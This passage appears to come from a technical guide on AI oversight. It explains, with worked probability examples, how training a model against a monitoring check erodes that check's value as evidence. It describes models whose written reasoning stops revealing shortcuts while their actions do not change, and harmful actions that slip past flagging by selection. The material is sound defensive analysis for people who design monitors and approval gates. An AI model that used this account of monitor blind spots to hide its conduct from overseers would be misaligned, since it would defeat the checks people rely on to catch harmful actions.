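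Suppose a gate checks the reasoning for shortcuts and flags every one that the model mentions, along with 10% of acceptable work. Before the training, a pass would be nine times as likely from acceptable work as from a shortcut (0.9/0.1), and three straight passes would be enough for approval. Afterwards, a pass would be only 2.25 times as likely (0.9/0.4). If the gate kept its old multipliers and the checks were independent, three straight passes would let through 6.4% of shortcuts instead of 0.1%. The gate would also raise fewer flags, so the operator might conclude that the model had become safer.

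Selection alone can produce this effect, even if the model does not plan to hide anything. Suppose that out of 100 harmful actions, a check always flags 70 and never flags the other 30. Training that penalizes flags removes 63 of the 70 and leaves the 30 untouched. The number of harmful actions falls from 100 to 37, but the check now flags only 7 of those 37, or 19%. It therefore provides much less information than before, and a pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9 instead of 0.33.

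Training against a check is a trade-off. Penalizing flagged actions may greatly reduce harm, as in the example, but it is a mistake to count the same check as strong evidence afterwards. The developer can keep some checks out of training and use only those in the gate. Any check that influenced training needs new flag rates, measured on harmful actions from the trained model. Old examples would make the check look better than it is, because they include the 63 actions that the model no longer takes.

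Written reasoning is especially easy to spoil as evidence, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. A record of which files a command deleted is more reliable. If that record is complete, a model trained against deletions can succeed only by deleting fewer files.

Fresh measurements describe the model and the conditions under which they were taken. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that approval based on past conduct does not bound later conduct once inspection ends. An approval should therefore cover only the action the gate checked, and the agent's next irreversible action needs its own checks.
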